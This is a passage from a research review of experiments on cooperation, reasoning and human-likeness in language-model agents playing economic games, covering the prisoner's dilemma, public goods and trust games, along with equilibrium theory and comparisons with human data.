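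The prompt also required every model to justify its decisions in words. The results therefore compare ordinary models with models that their developer had trained to reason, rather than agents that give reasons with agents that don't. The training may have changed much else.

### Comparing a model with itself

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because OpenAI released o1 seven months later and trained it differently. Nobody outside the company knows how o1 would play with its reasoning switched off. Li and Shirado assume that the paired models share their foundations, so that reasoning is the main difference. Switching reasoning on and off within one model avoids this assumption.

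Affonso's results show how much training can matter. Across ten games that test cooperation, the average rate ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of the variation than model size or reasoning ability did. Developers also moved in opposite directions over time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 56.8% for version 3. A researcher who compared an old model with a new one, and put the difference down to reasoning, could have got a large effect in either direction. (The OpenAI series is also hard to interpret for another reason. Affonso lists GPT-5 Nano as a standard model, although it has built-in reasoning, so reasoning may account for part of its low rate.)

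The study includes three pairs of versions with and without a thinking mode, the developers' term for built-in reasoning. In two of the pairs, both versions are the same model with the mode switched on or off. The prompts gave the number of rounds, usually ten, and each agent saw the full history of the game. Each table cell lists the standard version first.

| Models compared | Cooperation rate | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
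|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off / on | 39.8% / 39.3% | 68.5% / 67.9% | 5.1% / 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off / on | 28.5% / 26.5% | 54.0% / 50.1% | 11.1% / 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 31.0% / 36.6% | 54.8% / 50.7% | 8.8% / 22.8% |

Thinking barely changed the overall cooperation rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made both slightly less forgiving, but most of that change is not visible in an average over all rounds. In the same three pairs, thinking raised scores for strategic depth, which come from the guessing game described in earlier sections and the centipede game, in which two players take turns either claiming a growing pot or passing it on. Thinking therefore improved play in games that reward looking several steps ahead but had no consistent effect on cooperation.

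The effects may be small partly because the standard models in this study also wrote out visible text while they decided, so the study compared some reasoning with more reasoning. Li and Shirado's GPT-4o experiment compared some reasoning with none, and the first few reasoning steps may produce most of the effect.

The two studies rank DeepSeek's two models in opposite orders. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, V3 contributed in 23% of trials and R1 in none. Affonso found R1 more cooperative by 5.6 percentage points, although the confidence intervals just overlap. The last column of the table suggests that the difference depends on whether a game is repeated. R1 cooperated more in Affonso's study because it was much more likely than V3 to cooperate after a partner had defected, though it was no more likely to return a partner's cooperation. In a one-shot game, there is no earlier defection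 to respond to. The studies also used different mixes of games and reached the models through different services, which may have run different versions.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, V3 gave 14.3 of its 20 tokens on average and was never among the free-riders. V3 therefore looks selfish, moderately cooperative or very cooperative depending on the experiment. The difference between V3 and R1 in any one of these studies is specific to that game and prompt, so researchers can't assume it will hold in another simulation.

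### Recent models that defect without reasoning

Later evidence casts doubt on the other half of the pattern, the spontaneous giving. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, a Qwen3-30B model without built-in reasoning, and the older GPT-4o. The models played one-shot versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the trust game, as well as the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each set a price between $2 and $5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The recent models defected in all four games, in most cases every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about 20% of the time.

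Tewolde and colleagues conclude that models now fail to cooperate whether or not they reason, but the evidence that this holds without reasoning comes from a clean comparison within a single model. The researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash once with reasoning and once without, and it defected in both versions. It was the only model ever asked for a decision alone. All the others had a step-by-step prompt, including the Qwen model that the paper counts as a non-reasoning model.

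Tewolde and colleagues speculate that one reason may be that developers now train all their models on reasoning text from earlier ones. A model trained on thousands of analyses of the prisoner's dilemma may defect without reasoning first, because that is what those analyses usually recommend. Reasoning then can't reduce cooperation much, because the model rarely cooperates anyway. GPT-4o started at the other extreme, with a cooperation rate of 96%, which could fall a long way but hardly rise. Researchers should therefore check how often a model cooperates without reasoning before they interpret a small or large effect of reasoning.

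Despite the low rates, recent models do cooperate in some settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in one-shot games in Tewolde and colleagues' study, but in Affonso's it cooperated in 69% of decisions overall and in every opening round. The prospect of further rounds probably accounts for some of this cooperation, but not all of it. In the last of ten announced rounds, when cooperating could no longer influence later play, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated 32% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never.

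The studies also differ in the goals they gave agents. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, while the sample prompts published by Affonso and by Li and Shirado give the rules but no goal.

### When defection is the correct answer

In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0, so defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. Defection is the correct choice for an agent instructed to maximise its own points in a single round, and an agent that cooperates has either miscalculated or ignored the instruction. GPT-4o cooperated half the time, which is poor play by this standard. In some replies, it identified one action as better but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

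Without a stated goal, the answer depends on how much the agent cares about the others. Suppose it values a point for another player at *w* times a point for itself. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, contributing costs the agent 50 points and gives the other three 150 in total, so it should contribute if

150*w* > 50, or *w* > 1/3

In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives up 100 points and its partner gains 200, so cooperation is the better choice only if *w*, the weight the agent gives its partner's points relative to its own, is above 1/2. Neither prompt specifies *w*. An agent that writes "ensure self-interest" sets it to zero, which makes defection correct. In that example, the agent adopted that goal in its reasoning and did not find an error in the cooperative answer.

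To separate the two influences, a researcher would have to run agents with and without a stated goal, each with and without reasoning. None of these experiments tested all four combinations. Affonso planned to vary the goal but didn't run those conditions at scale.

A change in the rules can make cooperation the better choice even for a selfish player. Suppose that both players in Tewolde and colleagues' game first sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 2 points instead of 0, which is more than the 1 point for defecting back, so cooperation is better whatever the partner does.

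Tewolde and colleagues let agents propose contracts of this kind and vote on them. They also tested a mediator, to which players can delegate their decision, and repeated play, either with a fixed partner or with changing partners whose recent record is visible. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | All models | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
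|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Changing partners with a visible record | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Same partner, repeated rounds | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.06 |

Scores can exceed 1 because a contract can move points from one player to another. Scores varied greatly with the arrangement, but reasoning had almost no effect on them. The margins of error for the two Gemini columns overlap in every row. The scores are payoffs, which also depend on what the partners do, so they measure cooperation only indirectly. Still, if reasoning had simply made Gemini 3 Flash greedier in general, it should have done worse where cooperation pays, and it didn't.

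Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, kept the same prisoner's dilemma and payoffs but changed what the agents knew. They again told agents to maximise their own points, and also told them how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own (60%, for example). Every recent model they tested defected essentially every time without this information. When given it, six of the nine models switched from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at high similarity.

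Some of the agents justified the switch with a calculation. Let *s* be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent, and suppose that the partner otherwise defects. Then

expected points from cooperating = 2*s*

expected points from defecting = 1

and cooperating pays if *s* is above 50%. Larger gains from cooperation lower the threshold. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 points and the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 3 to 6, the threshold fell to 20%, and several models began to cooperate at much lower similarity.

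Philosophers disagree about whether this calculation is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Under causal decision theory it is not, because the choice doesn't cause the partner to do anything, and defecting still earns one point more whatever the partner does. Two agents can therefore reason carefully towards the same selfish goal and reach opposite answers. GPT-5.4 mini consistently followed the causal argument and defected even at 100% similarity.

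Kundu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning, from none to high. The overall pattern hardly changed, but agents that moved gradually from defection to cooperation over a wide range of similarity scores at low effort switched abruptly at high effort, at about 50%, the calculated threshold. More reasoning brought them closer to the strategy that maximises points under the evidential argument, which was to defect below the threshold and cooperate above it. With only ten samples per decision, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between the levels.

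The agents paid less attention to whether the similarity score could predict how a partner would play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses.

In many simulations, all agents run on the same model with nearly the same prompt, so their choices are similar. The prompt usually doesn't mention this, and the agents treat their partners as strangers. Telling the agents that they are all copies of one model may raise cooperation sharply, but the simulation then no longer represents people who know little about one another.

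## Repeated games: predicting the partner and reasoning over past moves

When agents play each other repeatedly, one agent's move can change how its partner plays later. An agent can return a partner's cooperation (reciprocity), answer a defection by defecting (retaliation), and later go back to cooperating (forgiveness). In the ten-round public goods groups described earlier, the GPT-4o agents that contributed less and less alongside o1 free-riders were probably retaliating. Repeated games also give an agent more to reason about, because its prompt contains the partner's past moves as well as the payoffs.

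### When future rounds make cooperation pay

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability *δ*, and that both players follow the same plan: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. Each of them expects to earn

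3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*)

A player who defects now gets 5 points once and 1 in every later round, or

5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Defecting brings no gain if *δ* is at least 1/2. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium, which it never is in a single round. For any prisoner's dilemma the condition is

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

where *T* is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection.

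Permanent punishment is harsher than necessary. If the players return to cooperation after three rounds of mutual defection, a defector gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in each of those three rounds that takes place. Cooperation then holds if *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ ≥ 1, or when *δ* is at least about 0.54. Forgiveness raises the threshold only slightly, and it matters for agents that pick their tokens partly by chance. These agents will occasionally defect by accident, and under permanent punishment a single accident ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

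Always defecting is also an equilibrium for any value of *δ*, because a player who cooperates with a constant defector only loses points. Cooperation can therefore last when the condition holds, but it may not. The condition also applies only if the players don't know which round is last. If both know that round ten is the last, neither can punish a defection in that round, so selfish players defect. Cooperating in round nine then earns no reward in round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

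Finally, the players need to see past moves. An agent with a history length of 0 can't reward or punish its partner's earlier moves, and if the partner can't see them either, the game is in effect a series of one-shot dilemmas.

### Asking for a prediction before the choice

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games. The models answered with a single token, so they wrote no reasoning, and they ran at temperature 0, which made their choices almost deterministic.

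In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected in the first round, even though the opponent cooperated in the other nine. This is equilibrium play because both sides had a known last round, and GPT-4 scored well with it. It resumed cooperating when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

GPT-4's play was harder to defend in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. Two players each choose football or ballet, and neither scores unless they choose the same. If both choose football, one player gets 10 points and the other gets 7, and if both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. People often solve this by taking turns, so the researchers programmed an opponent to alternate, starting with the option that gave GPT-4 more points. GPT-4 chose that option in all ten rounds. It matched the opponent in five of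 them and earned 50 points, when taking turns would have earned it 85.

When asked only to predict the opponent's next move, GPT-4 was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when the prompt described a game between two other players. The direct prompt gave it no chance to write down a prediction before choosing, so Akata and colleagues asked for a prediction first and then a choice, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this method, GPT-4 took turns from round 5 onwards and matched the opponent in eight of ten rounds, bringing its score to 71.

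They then tested the prompt with 195 people recruited online. Each person was told that the opponent might be a human or a program, then played ten rounds of both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. The table gives the estimated effect of adding that step. The scores and rates are on different scales, so only the signs and intervals are comparable across rows.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
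|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: person's average score | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 |
| Battle of the Sexes: both chose the same option | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: person's average score | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperated | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 |

People coordinated better with the version that predicted first and were more likely to believe they had been playing another person. In the prisoner's dilemma, predicting first raised joint cooperation a little and made no clear difference to scores.

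This may be because the best choice in the Battle of the Sexes depends entirely on what the partner does, so an agent that predicts correctly knows which move to make. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whichever move the agent predicts.

A general step-by-step prompt lets the model choose what to reason about, and in Li and Shirado's public goods game GPT-4o wrote about its self-interest. The prediction prompt sets the topic and needs very little text. Akata and colleagues did not run a general step-by-step prompt with the same human partners, so their experiment doesn't test whether "think step by step" would have done as well. GPT-4 is also an old model, from 2023, and a newer one with built-in reasoning may predict its partner without being asked.

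### Longer histories, with and without reasoning

Ten rounds are too few to show how a long record affects an agent. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds with seven open-weight models. They used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which both players move at once. All the agents in a game ran on the same model and saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers ran every combination three times.

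Agents were told to maximise their total long-run payoff and that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. By the formula above, cooperation can be an equilibrium once the continuation probability reaches 1/4 in the traveller's dilemma, 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 5/8 in the trust game, so 99% is more than enough in all four. In one version of the prompt, agents were asked to reason in up to 500 words before acting, and in the other they were asked to output only their action.

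When models reasoned, longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. As the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation in these combinations fell by between 3 percentage points (Mistral-7B in the trust game) and 85 percentage points (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game). In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90% or higher throughout that range.

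Averaging Liu and colleagues' full results over all 28 combinations gives a simple picture of what reasoning changed:

| Visible rounds | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 23% |
| 2 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 66% | 62% |
| 80 | 60% | 50% |

Reasoning made agents more sensitive to history, both when they could see past rounds and when they couldn't. The effect at 0 visible rounds is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, where the seven models cooperated 97% of the time on average without reasoning and 43% with it. One visible round raised the reasoning agents' cooperation to almost 100%. This is roughly what the theory recommends, since a partner who remembers nothing can't reward cooperation. The agents without reasoning cooperated in that game whether or not anyone could reciprocate.

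At 80 visible rounds the averages hide very large differences between models. Each cell below gives the cooperation rate without reasoning first.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 / 100 | 0 / 53 | 100 / 35 | 0 / 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 / 21 | 14 / 5 | 11 / 3 | 21 / 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 / 100 | 9 / 4 | 16 / 13 | 2 / 7 |
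| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 / 100 | 70 / 46 | 67 / 100 | 10 / 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 85 | 100 / 50 | 18 / 17 | 45 / 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 85 / 8 | 100 / 98 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 cells, raised it in 4 and made no difference in 7. Liu and colleagues highlight Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, where it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. They picked this game because it produced the model's largest drop. In the other three games, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated, with or without reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's largest drop in any game was 5 points.

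Cooperation also collapsed without written reasoning. As the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91% to 2% in the trust game and from 80% to 9% in the public goods game. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 97% to 25% in the prisoner's dilemma, by exactly as many points as with reasoning. Of the 18 combinations in which cooperation fell with reasoning, the fall was smaller without it in 14. Two of those 14 mean little, because Gemma-3-12B hardly cooperated at all in them without reasoning and had almost nothing to lose. (The two GPT-OSS models also have built-in reasoning, and Liu and colleagues don't report switching it off, so their "no reasoning" runs may contain some.)

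There are other reasons to be cautious about single cells. With only three runs, one early breakdown in cooperation can decide a result. Llama-4-Scout-17B's 67% in the traveller's dilemma has a standard deviation of 47 points, which is consistent with two runs of nearly full cooperation and one of nearly none. The results without reasoning at a history length of 3 also look wrong. Gemma-3-12B contributed 79% of the time in the public goods game at that length and never at any other. Several other models' results shift similarly at that length, each time towards their results with reasoning, so some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

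### What the long record does to an agent

The printed replies suggest how a long history can block forgiveness. With two visible rounds, a Gemma-3-12B agent in the trust game noted that its partner had just defected, but cooperated anyway to break the pattern. With 80 visible rounds, the same model wrote that the partner "continues to consistently choose A1", the label for defection, and saw no reason to change. Both players then earned 4 points a round when they could have earned 10. Neither could tell from the record that the other was also just copying its partner's moves.

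Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in three ways, starting with word counts in 378,000 pieces of reasoning. They counted forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", and terms of caution or pattern-following, such as "risk" and "consistently". At 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the terms counted in the ten combinations that stayed cooperative and 34% in the other 18. In a separate count, GPT-OSS-20B's use of cooperative words fell by 57% between 2 and 80 visible rounds, while its use of words about betrayal and danger fell slightly. Its agents were writing less about what they could gain together, rather than becoming more suspicious.

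This is weak evidence about causes, because agents in a game full of defections will write less about mutual benefit, whatever started the defections. The word lists are also crude. "Consistently" counts as backward-looking, but cooperative agents also used it to describe partners who had consistently cooperated.

In a second test, which used the trust game, the researchers still showed agents 80 past rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The middle column below comes from the main experiment, where agents saw only two real rounds.

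| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 51% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 29% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 51% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 45% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 38% | 45% |

The number of visible rounds is the same in the first and last columns, so the length of the history can't explain the collapse. All five models cooperated more with the long invented record than with a short real one. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, most of the benefit disappeared, and Llama-4-Scout-17B was down to 12%.

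The result is less clear as evidence of a flaw in the agents, because the invented rounds falsely showed that their partner had an excellent record, and any sensible reciprocator would cooperate more with such a partner. The agents' mistake in the real games was that they never tried to repair a bad record, although with a 99% chance of another round, a few attempts could have earned back what they lost at first.

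In the third test, Liu and colleagues changed the reasoning by giving Mistral-7B extra training on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. They selected the examples for their style, regardless of the action each one ended with. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rate rose from 50% to 99.9% in the public goods game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma.

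Because 98% of the forward-looking reasoning ended in cooperation, the model may have learned a general habit of cooperating rather than to think ahead. It did not just learn to output a label. The cooperative action is called A0 in the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but in the traveller's dilemma A0 is the least cooperative claim and A3 the most cooperative, and the model still moved to A3. A game against a partner that always defects would help show whether the model thinks ahead, because an agent that weighs future payoffs should stop cooperating with such a partner. However, the trained agents played only copies of themselves.

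A comparison of agents with different history lengths in the same game adds some support. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent that could see 2 past rounds played the public goods game with two that could see 80, it contributed 38% of the time and they contributed 5%, even though all three played through the same sequence of moves. For Llama-4-Scout-17B, the gap was less than one percentage point.

History length therefore affects a simulation's results as well as its cost. As the earlier section on costs showed, caching can make a full history cheaper than a short one, but the full history may also make the population much less cooperative. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and others (2021) in which people also cooperated less when they had a very long memory of past play, so the less cooperative population is not necessarily less realistic.

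### A proof that reasoning agents reach an equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion, first with a proof and then with experiments. The theorem covers agents that use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about a partner's strategy as they watch it play, and that eventually choose a nearly optimal continuation of the game given those beliefs. Kang proves that when all players are like this, the rest of the game eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

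Predicting the partner can work even when the partner is learning too, because a strategy in a repeated game is a rule that assigns a move, or a probability of each move, to every possible history. A partner that learns changes its moves while still following one such rule, and the agent learns about that rule.

Economists had proved similar results for players who always choose the best reply to their full set of beliefs. Language models choose partly by chance, so Kang assumes something weaker, called posterior-sampling best response. The agent draws one hypothesis about its partner's strategy, with a probability equal to its belief in it, and plays the best reply to that hypothesis. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its partner forgives after three rounds and gives a 10% chance to a partner that never forgives. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss from replying to a single draw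 is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ:

1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18

As evidence accumulates and one hypothesis takes nearly all the probability, this limit shrinks towards 0.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent's initial beliefs must not rule out anything that the partner will actually do. For the sampling method, the partner's true strategy must be on a finite list that the agent considers.
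- Play must eventually reveal which strategy on the list is the true one, apart from differences that wouldn't change the agent's best reply.
- The agent must carry out the plan it has selected.
- The game must not belong to a class that includes rock-paper-scissors, where no pair of fixed choices is stable.

Kang cites research suggesting that language models learn from their prompts in an approximately Bayesian way, but that doesn't establish that a given model meets these conditions in a given simulation. The theorem also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium as well. The mutual defection that many of Liu and colleagues' agents fell into is therefore consistent with the theorem.

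A second theorem applies to the prediction prompt used by Akata and colleagues. Agents that predict the next move correctly and then choose the best reply for that round alone will settle on an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, an agent has to consider how its partner will respond in later rounds.

Kang tested both predictions by having Qwen 3.5-27B play against a copy of itself in five games, including the Battle of the Sexes, a prisoner's dilemma and a game between a seller and a buyer who can't check quality in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, so the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least 2/5. The experiment used a probability of 3/4 after 200 guaranteed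 rounds.

The agents chose their moves in one of three ways. Some answered directly, with Qwen's built-in reasoning suppressed. Others first predicted the partner's next move. A third group had the model name the partner's strategy from a list, then simulated several strategies against it and picked the most profitable. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium, over 20 runs of each game.

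| How the agent chose | Any equilibrium | The cooperative plan in the prompt | The same plan, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, reasoning suppressed | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% in every game | 0–10% |
| After predicting the next move | 100% in every game | 0% in every game | 0–15% |
| After inferring a strategy and simulating replies | 100% in every game | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

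With its reasoning suppressed, Qwen still reached a stable outcome in every game except the one between seller and buyer. But it never followed the cooperative plan, even though the prompt in those runs described the plan and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. Predicting the partner's next move didn't help. The strategy-based design still did far better than the others when agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results (last column).

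The experiment fits the theory well but provides little evidence about ordinary reasoning, because none of the three designs lets Qwen reason in its usual way. The successful design also does much of the model's work by supplying a list of strategies and a procedure for comparing their long-run payoffs, neither of which a prompt like "think step by step" provides.

The direct answers also look quite different from those of Liu and colleagues' models, which nearly always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning. Most of those models are older than Qwen 3.5, and the recent models in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games likewise defected whether or not they reasoned.

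Kang's successful agents played at least 200 rounds with every move public, and they kept cooperating despite the long record. They had a cooperative plan from the start, so their record presumably contained few defections, like the invented histories that restored cooperation in the trust game.

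## Whether reasoning makes simulated people more realistic

In most of the repeated games above, agents played copies of themselves. Two people may not behave the way two copies of Qwen do, so researchers who want to simulate people have to compare the agents with human data. Reasoning made agents' behavior more human-like in some of these comparisons and less so in others, partly because researchers measure similarity in different ways.

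### Matching the average and missing the spread

Suppose 100 people play the public goods game from the first section. Thirty contribute nothing, 40 contribute 10 tokens and 30 contribute all 20. A researcher simulates them with two populations of agents.

| Contribution | People | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 30 | 0 | 35 |
| 10 tokens | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 20 tokens | 30 | 0 | 25 |
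| Average | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Population A has exactly the right average, but none of its agents behave like the 60 people who gave everything or nothing. Population B is a much better copy even though its average is wrong. If the researcher tests a fine for contributing nothing, population A will show no effect, because all of its agents already contribute something.

Total variation distance measures the mismatch as half the sum of the differences between the shares:

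TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ<sub>*a*</sub> |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|

Here *P*(*a*) is the share of people who choose action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the share of agents who do. The result is the smallest share of agents that would have to change their choice to match the people, which is 60% for population A and 5% for population B. Wasserstein distance, which Trencsenyi and colleagues applied to guesses, also includes how far those agents would have to move. In population A, 60 agents would each move by 10 tokens, an average of 6 tokens over the whole population. In population B, five agents would each move by 20 tokens, an average of 1.

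A step-by-step prompt can bring the average of simulated responses closer to the human average while making their spread less realistic, or the reverse. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which covers experiments in operations management, therefore reports the two errors separately when it evaluates such prompts. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), encouraging models to reason step by step had little effect on most of the results, but it raised every model's learning score above the human level and made the scores less varied.

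### A lottery and an ultimatum

Fan and colleagues tested step-by-step prompts on single decisions, using 40 agents that all ran on Llama 3.3 70B. In the lottery, each agent chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of *n* tokens. The gamble pays *n*/2 on average, so an agent that cares only about the average should switch to it once *n* passes 100. The agents switched at about 125 with an ordinary prompt and at about 140 with a step-by-step prompt.

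One way to express this caution is to suppose that an agent values *x* tokens at *x*<sup>*σ*</sup>. The two options are then equally good when 50<sup>*σ*</sup> = ½*n*<sup>*σ*</sup>, so the switching point is

*n* = 50 · 2<sup>1/*σ*</sup>

An agent with *σ* = 1 switches at 100. Switching points of 125 and 140 correspond to *σ* of about 0.76 and 0.67. Reasoning moved these agents further from the choice that maximises average winnings, the opposite of its effect in the two-thirds game.

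Different setups may explain part of the 15-token gap. The figure of 125 comes from a hosted version of the model at temperature 0.5, whereas Fan and colleagues ran the step-by-step prompt on their own servers at 0.7. They describe the original switching point as human-like, but they didn't have people play the same lottery, so the experiment can't show whether 125 or 140 is more realistic.

In the ultimatum game, Fan and colleagues put six worked examples before the question, each with its reasoning. They varied the share of examples in which the responder accepted, from none to all. Depending on that share, the lowest offer that agents would accept ranged from roughly 10 to 40 tokens. In the lottery, varying the share of examples in which the player gambled barely changed the switching point, which stayed between 97 and 101. The lottery examples may have taught the agents to calculate the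 average payoff, whichever option the player chose, whereas no such calculation determines the lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game.

A researcher could use worked examples to move the agents' acceptance threshold to the human average, but this wouldn't reproduce the variation among people. Some people refuse 40 tokens and others accept 10, while agents given identical examples will tend to share one threshold. Giving different agents different mixtures of examples might reproduce this variation, though Fan and colleagues didn't test it.

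### Twenty models and 360 people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, did collect matching human data. They had 20 models and 360 people in the United States choose between gambles. The experiment used three basic pairs of gambles and varied whether participants saw the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and the order of the two options. For each version, Ge and colleagues calculated how often people and each model chose a given option, then correlated these rates across versions.

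Choices by the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal player who always maximises the average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.14 for people. None of these models was very similar to people, and the reasoning models were less similar than the conversational ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational, came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

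To find out how people and models differed, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles. When the odds were stated, people and most models had similar attitudes to risk and distorted probabilities to a similar degree. They differed mainly in decisiveness, meaning how reliably a player picks the option with the higher value under the fitted theory. A value near 0 means the player chooses almost at random, and the researchers capped the scale at 1,000.

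| Player | Group | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 832 | 711 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 815 | 857 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Conversational | 221 | 244 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Conversational | 181 | 149 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conversational | 205 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Conversational | 27 | 42 |
| People | – | 96 | 0.01 |

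When participants saw past outcomes instead of odds, decisiveness was 7 for people, at least 100 for the three reasoning models and at most 39 for the conversational models. In both formats, the reasoning models' choices mostly lacked the variation found in people's choices.

The figures for people pool 360 individuals, though, whereas those for a model come from repeated calls to the same model. For people, a value near 0 could mean that each person was unsure, or that each was sure but they disagreed. The difference doesn't matter in a one-shot simulation, but it does in a repeated game, because a population of firm cooperators and firm defectors will develop differently from one in which everyone is equally likely to cooperate or defect each round.

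Two features of the study limit how far it generalises. First, Ge and colleagues think people looked so unlike the payoff maximiser because the chosen gambles bring out people's departures from payoff maximisation, and a model that calculates well is bound to look unlike people on such gambles. Second, most of the comparisons are between different models. The open-weight pairs, which compare versions of the same model with and without reasoning training, mostly confirm the pattern, but the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B was slightly more human-like than its conversational counterpart.

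Swapping the order of the gambles, or presenting gains as losses, changed the choices of conversational models a lot but had much less effect on people and reasoning models. A researcher comparing two wordings of a policy could therefore find a large effect in conversational agents that people wouldn't show.

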